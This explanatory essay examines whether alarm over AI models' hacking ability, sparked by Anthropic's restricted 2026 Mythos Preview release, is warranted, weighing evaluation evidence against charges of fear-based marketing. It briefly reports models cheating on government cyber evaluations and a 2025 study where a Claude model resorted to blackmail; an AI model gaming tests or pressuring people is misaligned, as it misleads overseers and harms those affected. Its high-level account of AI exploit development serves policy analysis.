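# Is the alarm over AI hacking ability warranted? The dispute over hype and risk

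## The April 2026 release and the questions in dispute

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, announced on 7 April 2026 that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not sell to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be dangerous. Instead, it gave the model to a few dozen organisations that build or run important software, so they could find flaws in their own products before attackers did. Rivals and critics called this marketing, and many network security professionals thought the public reaction was overblown. Much of the argument is about which part of a hacker's work an AI model can do.

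### From a flaw to control of a network

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It is like a defect in a hotel's electronic locks that lets them open without the right card in some odd circumstance the manufacturer never thought to test. While the manufacturer doesn't know about the defect, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Once the manufacturer learns of it and issues a repair (for software, a patch), only the hotels that install the repair are safer. The others may be worse off than before, because thieves can learn from the repair where to look.

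To use the defect, somebody has to work out how to produce the odd circumstance on demand, on a real lock, and perhaps build a gadget for it. Security researchers call the search for flaws vulnerability discovery, the gadget an exploit, and the making of it exploit development. A long list of suspected defects may contain many false positives, or reported flaws that aren't real, and checking them takes the manufacturer time. A working exploit removes most of that doubt, and it is also what a thief wants. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that exploit development concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests of Mythos Preview. The model could turn a flaw into a building block for an attack, then join several such blocks into a complete attack.

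An exploit gives an intruder a foothold, which is control of a single machine, often one that holds little of value. The intruder then explores the network, collects passwords and other credentials that people have left exposed, and uses them to move from machine to machine, a stage known as lateral movement. The goal is an administrator account that controls all the machines. With one, an intruder can copy a company's records, or lock its computers and demand a ransom. Anthropic uses the phrase "agentic hacking" for a model's skill at performing several of these stages in addition to finding exploits.

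A network's security depends on more than whether its software has flaws. Many intruders log in with a stolen password and need no exploit. A flaw may also cause no harm if each account can reach only part of the network and staff monitor it for intrusions. Here, a well-defended system means a network with hardened settings, current patches, monitoring, and people who respond to alarms. Tests of AI models often include only some of these defenses.

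### The terms of the release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. This explains much of the urgency, because if hacking ability comes with skill at programming and reasoning, other developers' models will acquire it too. Anthropic expected that to happen before long, and thought the ability might reach people with no commitment to using it safely. The company reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it wanted defenders to have a head start.

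Project Glasswing gave access to the model to eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants could use the model to scan their own software and shared open-source software, and for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises someone to try to break in.

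Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose maintainers would have to deal with many of the reports. In return, partners would share what they learned "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

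Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but it did not promise to keep models of that class private. It hoped to offer them at scale eventually, once it had better safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring intended to stop a released model from helping attackers. It would test these first on a less dangerous model. The April announcement was therefore closer to a conditional delay than a permanent ban, which has some bearing on how to interpret the events of the summer.

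### The models from April to December

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's chief rival, made its own restricted release a week later, on 14 April. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with extra training for security work and fewer refusals. OpenAI first gave access to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. It planned to expand the wider programme, which gives verified defenders versions of its models with fewer obstacles, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

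On 23 April OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.5 to its paying customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability "High" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for grading models. The top grade is "Critical". A variant with restricted access, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed on 7 May. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained this first preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5. A new "cyber model" in the headlines may therefore be more permissive than the model already on sale but no more capable.

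On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic judged that its safeguards were ready and released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's filters detect a request related to hacking, a less capable model answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in under three months the company had gone from holding that no existing safeguards were adequate to offering a public version. Anthropic attributed the change to better filters. It expected partners to find Mythos 5 comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, at less than half the price.

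Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June; Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

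In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in an unreleased model called Astra. On 10 August, when the company gave vetted defenders a more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) went further than OpenAI had, describing Astra as having reached critical hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), rated it the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

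Anthropic had updated its own pair of models two days before. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that access was divided as it had been in June, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. On 6 October Anthropic opened a verification programme, through which security teams could apply for three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into it. The current versions in late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, were Fable 5.2, which anyone could buy, and Mythos 5.2, which security teams could apply to use.

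By the autumn, the two companies had similar arrangements, with a public model that blocks many hacking requests and a more permissive one for people who pass a check. Between April and December, the practical question changed from whether to release such a model at all to how strict the filters should be and who should be allowed to bypass them.

### What "alarm" can mean

Someone who calls the alarm warranted, or unwarranted, may have any of these claims in mind:

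1. AI models have a new ability to find and exploit software flaws.
2. The ability works against well-defended targets.
3. Attackers are using it, and harm is rising as a result.
4. Restricting access to the models is the right response.

These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one doesn't answer the next. Suppose the hotel's manager hears of a machine that finds defects in locks faster than almost any locksmith. She believes it because she has seen the manufacturer's repair notices. She doubts the machine would get a thief as far as her safe, because a guard watches her cameras and no guest's card opens more than one floor. The police tell her that burglaries in the town have not gone up. She may still want the makers to keep the machine off the market for a year, since the guesthouses down the road have the same locks and no guard. The owner of one of those guesthouses might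 believe everything she doubts and still oppose the restriction, because he needs the machine to find his own bad locks.

Whether the claim of a new ability holds depends on what the model is compared with. A model can be far ahead of last year's models and still do nothing that a skilled person with existing tools could not. Anthropic said in April that models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, which leaves the best humans ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. That supports the claim, but it makes the jump look less sudden than some of the coverage did.

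Finding a flaw in a program is little evidence that a model could successfully attack a defended target. OpenAI comes closest to claiming that ability in its rating of Astra. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find unknown flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. But the company added that the model must have the right tools and access, and a real attacker may lack both. The rating also concerns a September model, so it does not show that people who doubted Mythos Preview in April were wrong, though doubts that were reasonable then would need new evidence to apply to Astra.

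Harm depends on attackers as well as on models. Attackers have to obtain a capable model, bypass its safeguards or find one without any, and achieve more with it than they would have without it. Few attacks over the summer would therefore be compatible with Mythos Preview being as able as Anthropic said, because Anthropic had kept it from almost everyone. A rise in break-ins would not show that AI had caused it. In April, OpenAI wrote only that attackers were "experimenting" with new AI-driven approaches, not that damage had grown.

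Whether to restrict a model depends partly on a judgement about who should bear which risks, which tests of the model cannot settle alone. In April, OpenAI wrote that cyber risk was "already here and accelerating", but it did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of marketing by fear. Yet OpenAI was also restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber, so the two companies disagreed less about whether to restrict access than about how widely to grant it and by what test. OpenAI favoured identity checks that any legitimate defender could pass, while Anthropic had picked its partners. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview. The independent software developer Simon Willison sided with Anthropic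 in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Two months later, Anthropic itself objected to a restriction. It obeyed the government's order of 12 June, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company still held that the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards. It disagreed with the government about how much imperfection in those safeguards the public should accept.

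## The case for alarm

### Anthropic's evidence

The case for alarm begins with about a month of testing inside Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes the method. The team put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked Mythos Preview, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote up anything it found with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and a last copy discarded reports that were accurate but trivial. The team concentrated on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, because a model might reproduce the published solution to a known flaw from its training data.

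The oldest flaw had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that is known for its security and common in firewalls. It let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet traffic. The flaw combined two mistakes in the code that tracks which parts of a message have arrived. The first was harmless by itself, and the second looked impossible to trigger because one number would have to be below one limit and above a higher one at the same time. The model found that an extreme enough value would overflow the computer's arithmetic and pass both checks. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

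A second flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Security researchers had missed it despite spending years feeding FFmpeg millions of randomly generated files to see what would break it. A specially built video could make the program write a few bytes outside its allotted memory and crash. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, but the find impressed them because so many people and tools had already checked FFmpeg for flaws.

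Neither flaw gives an intruder control of a machine. The Firefox experiment comes closer to that. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, working from the same flaws, succeeded in 181 attempts and got partway in 29 more. The target was a stand-in for one part of Firefox. It lacked the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, which a real attacker would also have had to get through. Carlini and colleagues reported one case in which the model combined four browser flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

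Two other findings matter more to the argument than the age of any flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues did not say how often this worked. The model could also work backwards from a published fix to an exploit for machines that hadn't installed the fix. One such exploit, against Linux, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. That kind of work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

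### What anyone could confirm in April

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of severe flaws was much harder to check than these examples. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic would not describe the others while attackers could still use them. Anthropic's security contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated the figure of thousands from this sample, and Carlini and colleagues said they could not be certain of it. Anthropic sent the most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

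There was better evidence that the flaws were real, whatever their severity. Most were errors in how a program handles memory, which an automatic tool can detect when they occur. All 112 of the Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found earlier were genuine. The tool can't detect mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that skips a check, so false positives may be more common among those.

For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can later produce a different document that matches the code, so the company can't invent its evidence afterwards. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. But outsiders can't tell from a fingerprint what the document contains, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that the files could be empty. In April, outsiders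 could therefore check only a handful of examples and had to trust Anthropic about the thousands of others.

Outsiders could at least compare Mythos Preview with other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined results from about fifteen public tests and put the model around seven months ahead of the existing trend.

### The argument from pace

Someone who distrusts everything Anthropic publishes about itself can still be alarmed by the trend, because the best-known estimate of it comes from a government body. AISI measures what it calls a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, explains the procedure:

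1. Collect self-contained hacking tasks in which the model has to identify and exploit a weakness.
2. Record how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others.
3. Run each model on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
4. From the success rates, estimate how long a task can be, in human time, before the model's chance of success falls below 80%.
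5. Plot the best models by date and fit an exponential curve.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 16 minutes. This means it would succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones in the test.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it about 2.8 times as long after a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raised the yearly factor to about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon should take nearly two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. But less than eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six of its tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI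 said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Six tasks are not many, and AISI had timed few people on them. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so the true horizon of a model that passes them all could be slightly or far longer. The token limit lowers the estimate, but AISI keeps it because without one the newest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. AISI also found over the summer that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the 4.7-month figure depends partly on the test's settings. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which could inflate scores because a model that cheats can get the answer without showing the skill the task was meant to test.

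The general direction doesn't depend on these details. When AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These estimates are less independent than they look because they all measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human. That measure is imperfect for AI models, which find some quick human tasks hard and some slow ones easy.

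More importantly, the tasks test only some of the skills an intruder needs, and no defender tries to stop the model. AISI wrote that its results do not show how the ability will carry over to defended, real-world systems. Policy papers sometimes omit this qualification and report that "capabilities" double every few months, although a doubling of the horizon does not mean an attacker could do twice as much damage.

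By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI then said there was no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow down, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

### Why officials acted

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met bank executives in April to discuss the risks of Mythos Preview. The meeting strongly suggests that they took Anthropic's warning seriously, but it is only weak evidence that the warning was correct. Regulators have reason to pass on such a warning well before they are sure of it, because if the model turns out to be ordinary, the banks will have lost little time and perhaps done some overdue maintenance.

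The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned on 22 June that frontier models would pose a greater risk to cyber security than expected. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented, but the sentence it quoted from the agencies is milder than its headline. They wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", which is advice about how often to revise a plan.

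In its annual report, launched on 3 November, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, judged it "highly likely" that criminals after money would use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. On the fixed government scale that NCSC analysts use, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90%. The forecast would be fairly easy to fulfil, however, because one gang using such software in one attack on a hospital would be enough, even if the attack failed. The NCSC also expected Russia, China and other states to use AI routinely in their cyber activity.

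Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, went further at the launch and spoke of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he blamed organisations that had kept obsolete systems running for one more year and bought technology on price. He thought attackers could now find and exploit the resulting weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, though he did not think AI had created new ways to attack. The same report gives his argument some support. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts, and remote services. If Horne is right, AI can cause serious harm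 just by making ordinary attacks easier to carry out.

The NCSC held this view before Mythos Preview was announced. Its assessment of the threat to 2027, published the year before the announcement, judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and lead to more frequent and intense threats. Horne later predicted that by 2028 hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, as Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reported. In late October, the British government announced about £314 million for programmes to address the concern, including £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre that tracks vulnerabilities and £40 million for a unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents.

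### The national security argument

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, wants policymakers to treat the growth in AI hacking ability as a national security risk that needs urgent action. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* focuses mostly on the difficulty of patching. Users may have to install a patch on millions of machines, and hospitals and utilities often can't switch systems off to install it. IAPS cites a survey of 150 respondents by TXOne Networks, a security vendor, in which only 15% of organisations with industrial control systems applied patches monthly or more often. About half said they lacked the staff or expertise, and about half worried about downtime.

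IAPS expects a "discovery boom" as AI models find flaws that have accumulated over many years. It is most worried about flaws like the one found in 2021 in Log4j, a component of much other software. That flaw was easy to exploit and put millions of systems at risk overnight. IAPS thinks that if such discoveries became two or three times as common, they would overwhelm the people who patch software.

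IAPS also reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. This is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because nearly all of the fall came before 2026, and IAPS itself notes that through most of 2025 people were reporting AI-discovered flaws only in single or double digits. The latest figure may also be too low. If the average groups flaws by the date of disclosure, the 2026 group can contain only those that attackers exploited within a few months, since the slower cases have not happened yet.

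Governments have always been able to buy or discover zero-days and save them for important targets. IAPS argues that a rival state with enough computing power could instead search on demand for flaws in whatever software its target runs. It estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and on that basis expected them to match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner.

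AISI's measurements make a lag of that size plausible. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that these models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass, since no company controls access.

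Many of IAPS's recommendations are for funding vulnerability databases, open-source maintainers and help for local governments after an attack. It also wants a version of Project Glasswing for companies that make industrial control equipment, and continued limits on exports of computing hardware. IAPS acknowledges that most evaluations, including those of Mythos Preview, relied mainly on what the developer reported, so it wants the US government to be able to test models itself. It also wants better statistics on cyber incidents, to show whether AI is causing a measurable increase.

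### The reasoning, premise by premise

Few of these people and institutions hold exactly the same view, but a strong version of their shared argument runs as follows:

1. AI models can find serious flaws in important software and turn some of them into working exploits, with little human help. (Factual)
2. This ability is growing quickly, with a doubling time of months on the available tests. (Factual)
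3. Within about a year of a frontier model's release, people who would misuse its ability will have something comparable. (Factual, a forecast)
4. Many organisations take longer than that to find and repair their weaknesses. (Factual)
5. Unless defenders speed up, there will therefore be a period in which attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, and serious harm will result. (Factual, a forecast)
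6. When serious harm is likely and preparation takes longer than the warning will last, people should act before the harm is visible. (What to do)
7. The right actions include faster patching, public money for defence, and temporary limits on who can use the most capable models. (What to do)

The urgency comes from premises 3 and 4, though they get less attention than Mythos Preview itself. Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw to a software maker on the day it announces a model. Under its own rules, it may wait 135 days (about four and a half months) before publishing the details. At the fast end of AISI's estimate, an open-weight model of similar ability would already exist by then and could look for the same flaw. A water company that installs patches once a quarter may need three more months. Even if the open-weight model arrived at the slow end of the estimate, seven months, the company might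 only just have finished. This argument does not require the model to be better than the best human hackers.

The step to premise 5 is less certain, because finding a flaw is not the same as breaking in, and defenders can use the same models. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, the random-file testing that had missed the FFmpeg flaw. People feared fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it later became a standard way of making software safer. The most informed proponents of alarm are therefore worried about a dangerous period of transition. They don't say how long it will last, and the case for emergency measures is much stronger if it is three years than if it is three months. IAPS expects attackers to lead at first because they have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles. That is plausible, but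 it is a judgement about how people will behave, which can't be confirmed by testing a model.

Premise 6 is easy to accept when the precaution is a small burden, as it was for the bankers. It is harder to accept when the precaution keeps a useful tool from people. Premise 7 is therefore best judged in parts. The guesthouse owner, for example, could accept faster patching and reject the limits on access. The NCSC's own advice to organisations applies whether or not access is limited. In December Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, told them to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", to watch for intruders continuously, and to take offline any old system they could not protect. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Organisations now needed to do it sooner.

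## The charge of fear-based marketing

In April, almost everything the public knew about Mythos Preview came from the company selling it. Several critics said this was reason enough to distrust the alarm, and some called the warning a sales technique. Their complaints differed, and two of the most prominent conceded more than the headlines suggested.

### What the critics said

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the charge on the podcast Core Memory that month, when he called Anthropic's limited release "fear-based marketing". According to Urwin's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (2026), he saw the danger as an excuse for Anthropic to consolidate its technology and power. But Altman also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

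David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, had made a related charge six months before the announcement. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the officials who oversee it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that would hurt start-ups. In March he said that the company wanted a system in which developers would need Washington's permission to release a model or sell advanced chips. He conceded that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, as MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026) reported.

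Sacks largely agreed with Anthropic about Mythos Preview itself. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (Small, 2026) listed him among the critics who called the warning a marketing ploy. But in an episode of his podcast, All-In, released the same day, Sacks said that Anthropic had a habit of scaring people and that this time the danger was "more on the real side". His reason, reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026), was that a model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding bugs and combining them into an exploit.

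Perry Metzger, who chairs the AI policy group Alliance for the Future, focused more on how the warning affected demand for access. He said the hype had "spread like wildfire" because of the warning. A company that announces that only 40 organisations may use its product can expect others to ask for access.

Heidy Khlaaf makes the most technical criticism. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, and once worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she points out that Anthropic published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She adds that withholding the model kept experts from checking the company's claims, while letting it present the decision as a public service.

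These remarks contain three separate arguments:

1. Anthropic profits from fear, so its warnings are a form of advertising.
2. Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic says about the model.
3. Restricting the model concentrates power in a few companies and agencies.

One of these criticisms can be right even if the others are wrong. Someone who thinks Mythos Preview is extremely dangerous may still object to letting one company choose who can use it, and a claim that nobody can check may be true.

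### How a warning can sell

Most companies do not advertise their products as dangerous. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quotes the journalist Brian Phillips, who points out that the head of Ford does not launch a new pickup truck with speeches about the harm it might do. But a truck's danger to pedestrians does not attract buyers, while the skill that makes an AI model dangerous to a bank is the same skill the bank wants when it looks for flaws in its own software. Calling such a model too dangerous to sell therefore also presents it as the best one available.

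In the All-In episode transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), Sacks complained that Anthropic tends to publish an alarming study whenever it releases a model. His favourite example was a 2025 experiment in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail. Sacks said the researchers had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result, and that nobody had seen such blackmail in the real world since, although openly available models had caught up with the one in the study. This is a fair reply to anyone who took the study as a forecast, but it is weaker as a criticism of a test meant to find out whether a model would ever resort to blackmail.

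Some of Anthropic's behaviour fits the advertising theory badly. In the week after the announcement, its co-founder Jack Clark told a conference that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to have open-weight ones a year to a year and a half after that. Companies rarely promote a product by saying that competitors will soon match it. But Clark's remark also supported Anthropic's case for urgency, so it was not entirely against the company's interest.

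Fear may also harm a company's reputation as much as it helps. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the complaint that warnings like his had turned the public against AI. He accepted that the public has a negative view of AI but blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is wrong and the warnings are to blame, they have been poor marketing to the general public. They could still have been good marketing to banks and government agencies, which spend far more on security.

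### What withholding the model cost and earned

The advertising theory is more persuasive if the restriction cost Anthropic little. The company went without public sales of the model for nine weeks, and nobody outside it knows what those sales would have been worth. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, according to StationLM. If a public Mythos Preview had added 5% to that, to take an illustrative figure, the extra revenue over nine weeks would have been about $260 million. The real loss could be much smaller, because Anthropic continued to sell its other models and some of the customers who had to wait would have bought the new one in June.

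The $100 million in free usage was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Anthropic, at $30 billion a year, took in that much in about 29 hours. The figure was also a maximum, and it counted the usage at list price. Giving away its own service costs a company only what the service costs to run, unless the free users take computing capacity that paying customers would have used. Free trials for large customers are a common way to sell business software, and Anthropic had already said what participants would pay when the credits ran out.

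A company that calls its product a weapon also risks having the government treat it as one. This happened in June, when export controls led Anthropic to switch off both of its new models. The shutdown was probably the most expensive consequence of the danger, but it is weak evidence about the decision in April, since Anthropic may not have foreseen it.

The clearest gain was in Anthropic's standing with the US government, which had been terrible. In February President Trump had tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary had sought to declare the company a supply chain risk. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei had an appointment with the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the meeting a breakthrough and quoted a source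 close to the negotiations who thought it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the new model. Urwin adds that the National Security Agency decided to use Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and two other large banks reportedly got access at the urging of US officials.

These gains are real, but Anthropic would have made them even if its warning were honest. Intelligence agencies want a model like this because it is good at hacking. If the restriction had been only a marketing tactic, Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by giving the model to the NSA and to rivals such as Google and Microsoft, whose engineers could test whether it worked.

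The warning's effect on sales is harder to determine. Businesses using Claude for programming had already produced most of the growth that took revenue to $30 billion before anyone outside a small circle had heard of Mythos.

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview partly because it didn't have enough computers to offer the model to everyone. The model was expensive to use, and the public version came with a much lower price. Anthropic was also having trouble with heavy users that spring. It had just stopped customers from running OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on flat-rate subscriptions. According to the All-In hosts, it did this because some people paying $200 a month were using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens.

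A shortage of computing capacity would explain why the first release was small, but not the form of the second. Fable 5 passes requests related to hacking to a weaker model and answers most others itself, which makes more sense as a way to limit hacking than as a way to save computing power. The two explanations could both be true, since a company that could not have served the whole public in April would have found it easier to be cautious.

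### The precedent of GPT-2

People who thought they had seen this before usually had in mind GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Amodei worked there. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared people would use it to produce spam and misinformation. It released smaller versions over the following months and the full one in November 2019, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

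Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who hosts All-In with Sacks, called the outcome "a huge nothing burger" and the withholding of Mythos "mostly theater". The precedent, which involved some of the same people, shows that an AI company can announce a danger, attract a great deal of attention, and then release the model without visible disaster. Anyone who remembers it has reason to be slower to believe the next warning.

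But OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a prediction of how people would behave once they could generate fluent text cheaply, and nobody could verify it in February 2019. Anthropic's claim was partly about flaws in named programs, which the makers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg could check in their own code. There is also more than one possible explanation for the lack of obvious harm after GPT-2's release. The most likely seems to be that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, but the slow release may instead have given people time to prepare. Machine-written spam became a nuisance later, with much better models, so OpenAI may have been right about the kind of harm but wrong about which model would cause it.

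Palihapitiya's second argument has held up better. He said Anthropic's need for funding and customers would soon outweigh its caution, regardless of how secure the world's software was. Nine weeks later, the company was selling a version to the public. Anthropic attributed the timing to better filters, and commercial pressure would have given it a strong reason to finish those filters quickly.

The computer scientist Cal Newport draws the broadest conclusion in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, which is that people should now almost entirely discount what AI companies claim about their own products. This is reasonable advice about claims a company makes without evidence. It would be a mistake to extend it to everything a company publishes, because anyone can examine a patched flaw, whoever reported it.

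### What outsiders could not check

Khlaaf's complaint about false positives matters because checking reports takes time. Suppose two tools each find 100 real flaws in a company's software, but one produces 110 reports and the other 10,000. At an hour per report, an engineer would need about three weeks to check the first tool's output and about five years to check the second's. The developer of either tool could truthfully announce in a press release that the tool had found 100 flaws.

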